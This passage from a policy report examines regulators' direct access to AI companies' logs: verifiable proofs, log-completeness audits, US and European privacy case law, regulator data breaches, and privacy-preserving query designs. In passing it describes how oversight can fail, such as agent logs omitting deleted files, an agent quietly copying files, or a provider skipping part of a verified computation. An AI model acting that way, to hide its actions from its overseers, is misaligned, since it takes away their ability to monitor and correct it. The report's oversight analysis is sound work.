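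These proofs don't work for models as companies normally run them. They require exact whole-number arithmetic, while ordinary chatbots use rounded decimals that can come out slightly differently on different machines. Solberg reports that the top-ranked next token differs between FlashProve's version of its model and the original in 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. A company would therefore have to give the public the whole-number version, or its proofs would describe a slightly different model from the one people use.

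Song's system avoids this by checking random parts of the normal calculation and tolerating small rounding differences. But in its default setting, a provider could skip almost half of the calculation and still pass. Stricter settings need more samples and more resources. The system is also at an early stage and takes about seven and a half minutes to produce a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

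Proving a total is much easier than proving how a model produced an answer. *Theory Under Construction* (2026) describes a tool that proves a company has calculated a benchmark score correctly, without revealing the model's answers. The chatbot company could similarly prove that 7,200 of its stored harm scores were above the threshold. To prove that the scores were right, it would have to prove that it had run the classifier correctly on all 90 million answers.

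### What the company chose not to record

All these methods protect a record only after software creates it. An agent's log could pass every check and still omit which files the agent deleted, which can happen with OpenTelemetry's default settings.

Inspectors can look for such gaps by comparing the log with other evidence. Financial auditors check whether a company's books are complete by tracing outside evidence, such as a supplier's confirmation, back into them. An AI inspector could pick 20 services from the company's cloud bills and check that each one sends records to the feed. The inspector could also ask an engineer to have an agent delete a test file, then check what appears in the log. Repeating this after major software changes would help.

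An inspector can still miss a system that doesn't appear on any list. If a team has moved its experiments to unlogged servers, the regulator may only find out from an engineer who knows about the move. A live feed makes such a tip easier to check, because if the engineer names a server and a time, the regulator can look for matching records within minutes.

A regulator could also routinely sample complaints and check whether the events they describe appear in the feed. This would complement its test queries, because complaints come from real use, including situations officials hadn't thought to test. It wouldn't help with harms nobody notices, such as an agent quietly copying files from a company that doesn't monitor its own servers.

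## What are the legal, privacy and security limits on direct access?

An authority that collected 300,000 random chatbot conversations to find about three violations of a rule on weapons would also learn a lot about people who had broken no rules. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) used a classifier to check 179,057 ChatGPT conversations and found explicit personal health information in 21% of them. At that rate, more than 60,000 of the 300,000 conversations would contain such information.

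### What the logs contain

People also tell chatbots about their work, money, mental health and political views. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million user messages, and it was spread throughout people's conversation histories. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found personal data in 51% of conversations about health. The studies used different data and definitions, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

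Chatbots can draw out more personal information than a search engine would. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) studied women who had asked chatbots about subjects such as contraception and abortion. Some felt the chatbot's follow-up questions encouraged them to reveal more, and six recognised that government bodies could subpoena their conversations. If users thought a regulator routinely received everything they typed, some would presumably stop asking about their health, even if no official ever misused the information.

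Logs also contain business secrets, such as the contracts, source code and unannounced plans that employees paste in, and application makers' hidden instructions, which would interest their competitors. The Dutch authority can replace a player's name with a pseudonym because every gambling record contains the same few facts. Pseudonyms work less well for free text, because a user who mentions a rare disease, a job title and a small town may be easy to identify without a name.

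American courts have nevertheless ordered OpenAI to hand over conversations. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports that in January a federal court upheld orders for OpenAI to give 20 million de-identified ChatGPT logs, out of the tens of billions it keeps, to news organisations and other plaintiffs in a copyright case. The court rejected OpenAI's privacy objection, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. It also rejected OpenAI's offer to search for relevant conversations itself and produce only those. In March the court ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs of its models' output (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)).

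Privacy therefore doesn't always prevent access. But OpenAI argued its case to a judge before it handed anything over, and it might not have that chance if a regulator had a permanent feed of its data.

### American law on collecting customer records

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. It protects a company's records as well as a person's home.

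Los Angeles used to require hotels to record each guest's name, address, car, room, dates and method of payment, and to show these records to any police officer on request. A hotel operator who refused faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine, according to *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium*. Motel owners sued, and in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule 5–4 because owners had no chance to challenge a demand they thought was unreasonable before facing arrest.

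The Court set a modest requirement in its place. Little explains in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required* that a simple administrative subpoena will usually do, and that a neutral official has to review it only if the hotel objects. Police can guard the records in the meantime if they suspect tampering. The Court wanted to reduce the risk that officers would use inspections as a pretext to harass businesses. Little mentions a claim that police had used inspections this way against motels owned by Indian-Americans.

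There are exceptions for emergencies, for businesses that consent, and for "closely regulated" industries. The Court had recognised only four such industries: firearms dealing, liquor sales, mining and car scrapyards. *High court strikes down L.A. law on motel, hotel registry inspections* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) reports that the Court left out hotels because they do not pose a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare". A government could argue that AI models with strong hacking skills do pose such a risk, but the argument would be much weaker for a hiring tool or a homework chatbot.

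A 2018 New York City law would have required Airbnb, HomeAway and similar platforms to send the city a monthly file on every short-term rental, so that officials could look for illegal ones in the data instead of through inspections. In *Airbnb, Inc. v. City of N.Y.*, Judge Engelmayer (2019) blocked the law before it took effect.

Engelmayer found that a platform has its own reasons to keep customer records private, since competitors could exploit them and customers might leave. He therefore rejected the city's argument that the platforms had no privacy interest in data that was mostly about their users. An AI company could claim the same interest in its logs.

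Engelmayer credited the city with listing the data precisely and not sending officials into anyone's offices, but he called the scale of the demand "breathtaking". In 2016 it would have covered more than 700,000 Airbnb bookings, whether or not there was any reason to suspect them. The law had no end date, put few limits on sharing the data with other agencies, and gave platforms no neutral forum in which to challenge a monthly demand. The city said the feed would make enforcement easier, but it had sent the two companies only 15 targeted subpoenas, so it had little evidence that targeted requests didn't work. Engelmayer warned that, by the same reasoning, a city could collect every patient's medical records each month to look for fraud.

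His ruling was preliminary. The two sides settled in 2020, with the city agreeing to collect less data, so the courts never gave a final answer.

To obtain a permit in Los Angeles, electric scooter rental companies had to share each scooter's location with the city through an API called the Mobility Data Specification. The city received the start and end of each trip in real time and the route within 24 hours, but not riders' names. A rider sued, and in *Justin Sanchez v. Ladot* (Hurwitz, 2022), a federal appeals court ruled that collecting this data was not a search.

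The ruling relied on the *third-party doctrine*, under which people generally can't expect privacy for information they voluntarily give to a company. A rider knows the company has to track the scooter to charge for the trip. Scooters also pass from one rider to the next, so the feed doesn't follow one person all day as phone records can.

Critics doubted that the data were anonymous. ACLU of Northern California's *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation (Data Surveillance)* gives the example of a trip that starts at someone's home and ends at a therapist's office. Seven experts told the court in a brief that the trial judge had been wrong on this point, according to Albert's *Clinic Files Technologists’ Brief in Ninth Circuit Scooter Privacy Case* (2021). Hurwitz answered that officials who combined the data with other information to identify a rider would be making an inference,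 not conducting a search. The ruling might not let police get a named customer's location history without a warrant, according to ZwillGen's *Administrative Requirement for E-Scooter Location Records Not a Fourth Amendment Search* (2022).

*Sanchez* is a weak precedent for chatbot conversations, especially since the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States* in June 2026. In that case, police had used a warrant to get phone locations from Google and identify a bank robber. The Court held that getting the locations was a search, even though the data covered only a short period and the user had agreed to let Google store it. It compared the location records to emails and documents, which people reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. A conversation with a chatbot is surely more like an email than a scooter trip. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence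 Warrant Is a Search* (2026) concludes that the decision casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information in general.

*Chatrie* concerned a criminal investigation by police, so it doesn't settle what a regulator may collect. A search can also still be lawful if it is reasonable. But a feed of every conversation would invite challenges from the company, as in the Airbnb case, and from its users. Hourly totals for each model version would reveal nothing about individual users, though the company should still be able to contest the demand. A request for the records of one incident would be the easiest to defend, because it resembles the targeted subpoenas that Engelmayer preferred.

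The Stored Communications Act of 1986 also restricts what some communication and storage services can tell the government about their customers without consent or legal process. Engelmayer was not convinced that New York's law violated the Act, because the law required platforms to get hosts' consent and the platforms' terms of service already warned of disclosure to the authorities. Courts would have to decide whether the Act covers chatbots. Even if accepting the terms of service counted legally as consent, many users would never read them.

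### Necessity and proportionality in Europe

In Europe, an authority has to justify collecting personal data whether or not the collection counts as a search. The collection must be *necessary*, meaning that no less intrusive method would work as well, and *proportionate*, meaning that the benefit justifies the intrusion. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation also limits collection to what a stated purpose requires, and gives extra protection to data about matters such as health and political opinions.

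The EU's Court of Justice applied these rules in 2022 to Latvia's tax authority, which wanted an online marketplace to send it details of car advertisements every month, including sellers' phone numbers. The court said the authority could require this only if it needed the data for a specific purpose and collected them for no longer than strictly necessary. It ruled out indiscriminate collection.

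An AI authority would struggle to justify collecting conversations just to check which version of a model is running, because it can do that with fingerprints and totals. It would have a better case for collecting a small sample to check a company's harm labels, but it might have to explain why testing the classifier on a secret set of answers that had already been judged was not enough. The AI Act also requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data, protect trade secrets, and delete data they no longer need.

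The EU's rules on short-term rentals, which have applied since May 2026, set up a permanent data feed within these limits. In areas with a registration scheme, hosts get a registration number for each property. Platforms send data every month, or every quarter if they are small, to a national entry point, which passes it to the responsible authorities.

| | New York's 2018 law | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
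| Host | Name, address, phone number and email | Registration number |
| Property | Address and listing's web address | The same |
| Use | Days rented; whole home or part | Nights rented; number of guests |
| Money | Fees, rent and payment account | None |
| Coverage | Every short-term rental in the city | Areas with a registration scheme |
| Further use | Few limits | Listed authorities and purposes |

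The EU feed still covers hosts whom nobody suspects, which was one of Engelmayer's main complaints about New York's law. But the authorities already have the host's name from the registration, so the platform doesn't need to send it again with a phone number and bank details. Platforms report hosts' income to tax authorities separately, under another law. A similar feed for AI might contain only the model's version, the number of answers and the number blocked. The rental rules are about six months old, so it is too early to judge how well they work.

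In *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia's phone surveillance system violated the right to privacy. Russia made phone operators install equipment that gave the security services direct access to calls. Officers needed a court's permission to listen, but they did not have to show it to the operator. The European court found a violation even though Zakharov, an editor, could not prove that anyone had tapped his phone.

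The court considered such a system particularly prone to abuse because the operator would have no way of knowing if an officer listened without permission. Russian rules also banned the operators' equipment from logging interceptions, so supervisors could not discover unlawful ones. An AI regulator that could search conversations without the company or anyone else noticing would create some of the same risk, although secret surveillance of phone calls is far more intrusive than checking a chatbot's error rate. Making officials send each request to the company would be slower, but the company would know about each search.

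### Breaches at regulators

Every copy of a company's data is another target for thieves. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, learned in February 2025 that hackers had broken into its email system. They had probably had access to about 148,000 emails since roughly May 2023. SIFMA's *Data Security Reforms for Federal Financial Regulators (Joint Trades)* (2025), a letter to the US Treasury from four financial trade groups, points out that the OCC found out only because Microsoft noticed unusual activity. The OCC first said there was no indication of any impact on the financial sector, but six weeks later it acknowledged that the hackers had accessed highly sensitive information about banks' finances.

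Banks disconnected from the OCC and stopped sending it data, though some OCC examiners still expected them to submit sensitive files in the usual way. The letter also mentions a breach at the Treasury and one in 2023 at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The Bureau's inspector general later found that the Bureau did not properly limit access to confidential information from its supervision of firms.

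The trade groups asked for several changes:

- Regulators should meet security standards similar to those they impose on banks.
- They should tell affected firms about a breach within 72 hours. Banks must report their own incidents to regulators within 36.
- Firms should be able to keep sensitive data on their own systems, where examiners could read them but not freely copy them.
- Agencies should coordinate their examinations. Bank staff reported about 100 requests for information before an examination and 75–100 during it, a quarter of which duplicated another agency's.

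Banks have an interest in sharing less with their supervisors, but most of these requests seem reasonable. Keeping data at the firm, as the French gambling safe does, would reduce the number of copies. But a French operator can't read or secretly edit the records in its safe. The trade groups want banks to be able to redact details such as open vulnerabilities and weak controls, which a supervisor needs to know about. An examiner who can't take a copy might also struggle to prove later what a document said, though the bank could solve this by giving the regulator a digital fingerprint of each document.

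The OCC breach involved emails, so it is not specifically an argument against direct access. Losing self-reports can be just as dangerous as losing data obtained through direct access. An AI company's written account of how to get around its model's safeguards might help an attacker more than a million ordinary conversations would. But a central store of conversations from every large AI company would be a far more tempting target than any one company's logs, and a thief could use it for blackmail as well as fraud.

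### Misuse, expectations and blame

Even if nobody stole the data, a government could use a feed meant for AI safety to find political opponents or women seeking abortions. Courts can already order companies to hand over users' conversations, but a subpoena takes time and needs a reason, and the company can fight it. An official with a searchable copy could look someone up in minutes. A law could restrict the data to AI supervision and require a warrant before the police could see them, but a later government could repeal it. It would therefore be safer not to routinely send conversations to the authority.

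Crisanto and colleagues also object that if a financial authority has very detailed data, the public might unrealistically expect it to prevent any firm from failing. Expectations could be even higher for AI. Suppose a man plans an attack with a chatbot's help, and the conversation reaches the regulator's servers, where nobody reads it. After the attack, few people would accept the excuse that the regulator was only checking a sample. The regulator could publish in advance what it reads and how often, and leave most conversations with the company. It should still have to explain itself if its software flagged such a conversation and no official looked at it.

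Direct access can also blur responsibility for mistakes. Crisanto and colleagues discuss authorities that write reporting rules as computer code for firms to run. If faulty code causes an error in a bank's report, it is unclear who is liable. An AI company could similarly blame a regulator's classifier for missing harmful answers, or argue that the regulator had watched the feed for months without objecting.

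A law can partly address this by stating that the regulator's silence is not approval and that the company remains responsible for its product. But it would be unfair to fine a company for a wrong total if it had run the regulator's code correctly on complete data. The regulator should be responsible for errors in its own code, and the company for errors in the data it supplies and for harm it knew about.

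### Designs that expose less

Anthropic built a tool called Clio to study how people use its Claude models without having staff read the conversations. Claude summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Clio then groups similar summaries and drops any group that comes from too few users. Claude describes the remaining groups and checks the descriptions for private information. An analyst might learn that many people want help with job applications, but not who they are. Anthropic tested Clio on about 20,000 invented conversations and found that Clio reconstructed the mix of subjects with 94% accuracy.

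A regulator could use such summaries to spot common or unexpected uses of a chatbot, but it would miss rare ones. If the minimum group size were 100 users, the summaries would leave out requests from three people for help with weapons. The company also runs the model that writes the summaries, so the regulator could not check them without seeing some of the conversations.

OpenMined, a nonprofit, develops software that lets an outside researcher query a company's data without moving it. The researcher writes a program using fake data in the same format. The company reviews the program, runs it on the real data and returns the result. Like secure hardware, this method could let a regulator count harmful answers without collecting the conversations.

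The review protects users and trade secrets, but it also reveals what the regulator is looking for and lets the company delay or refuse awkward queries. Fake data may also lack some oddities of the real logs, so officials might misread a surprising result unless they could see a few examples.

Totals can also give away personal information. If one query shows that 41 users in a town discussed an illness, and the same query without one user's account shows 40, the two answers together reveal that this user discussed it. *Differential privacy* guards against this by adding random noise to each answer. If each person can change a count by at most one, a common method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, where a smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy. With ε = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 14, which hardly matters for a count of 7,200 but makes a count of three useless. Each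 further query also reveals a little more, so the regulator has to limit its queries, accept more noise or accept weaker privacy.

The regulator could also leave detailed records, such as an agent's full log, with the company until there is an incident. This fits the American preference for targeted requests. But the regulator would not see problems that nobody had noticed, and would need separate totals from ordinary use to work out how common a problem was. If only the company could declare an incident, a company with poor monitoring would rarely do so, so a credible complaint or a whistleblower's report should also allow the regulator to ask for records. If the company objects, a judge could decide.

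All these designs would be safer with a log of the regulator's own queries. It could record which official ran each query, when and for which case, and how many conversations came back. A data protection authority could then check whether an official had a good reason to look up a journalist's account. The log would help only if somebody reviewed it. The company should not always be able to read it, because the searches would reveal whom the regulator is investigating.

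Regulation 2026/1755 creates a conflict here because it lets the European Commission make a provider switch off logging during an evaluation. An evaluator who only sends test prompts doesn't read anyone's conversations, but one with employee-level access might reach servers that also store users' conversation logs. If the evaluator opened those logs while logging was off, the company would have no record of it. The European Court of Human Rights found a similar problem in Russia.

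The Commission could reduce this risk without revealing anything about the tests to the company. It would keep its own hash-chained log and send the latest fingerprint every day to the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. But the Commission could still leave entries out of its log, so the company should keep logging access to any server that holds users' conversations, even when it switches off logging for the tests.
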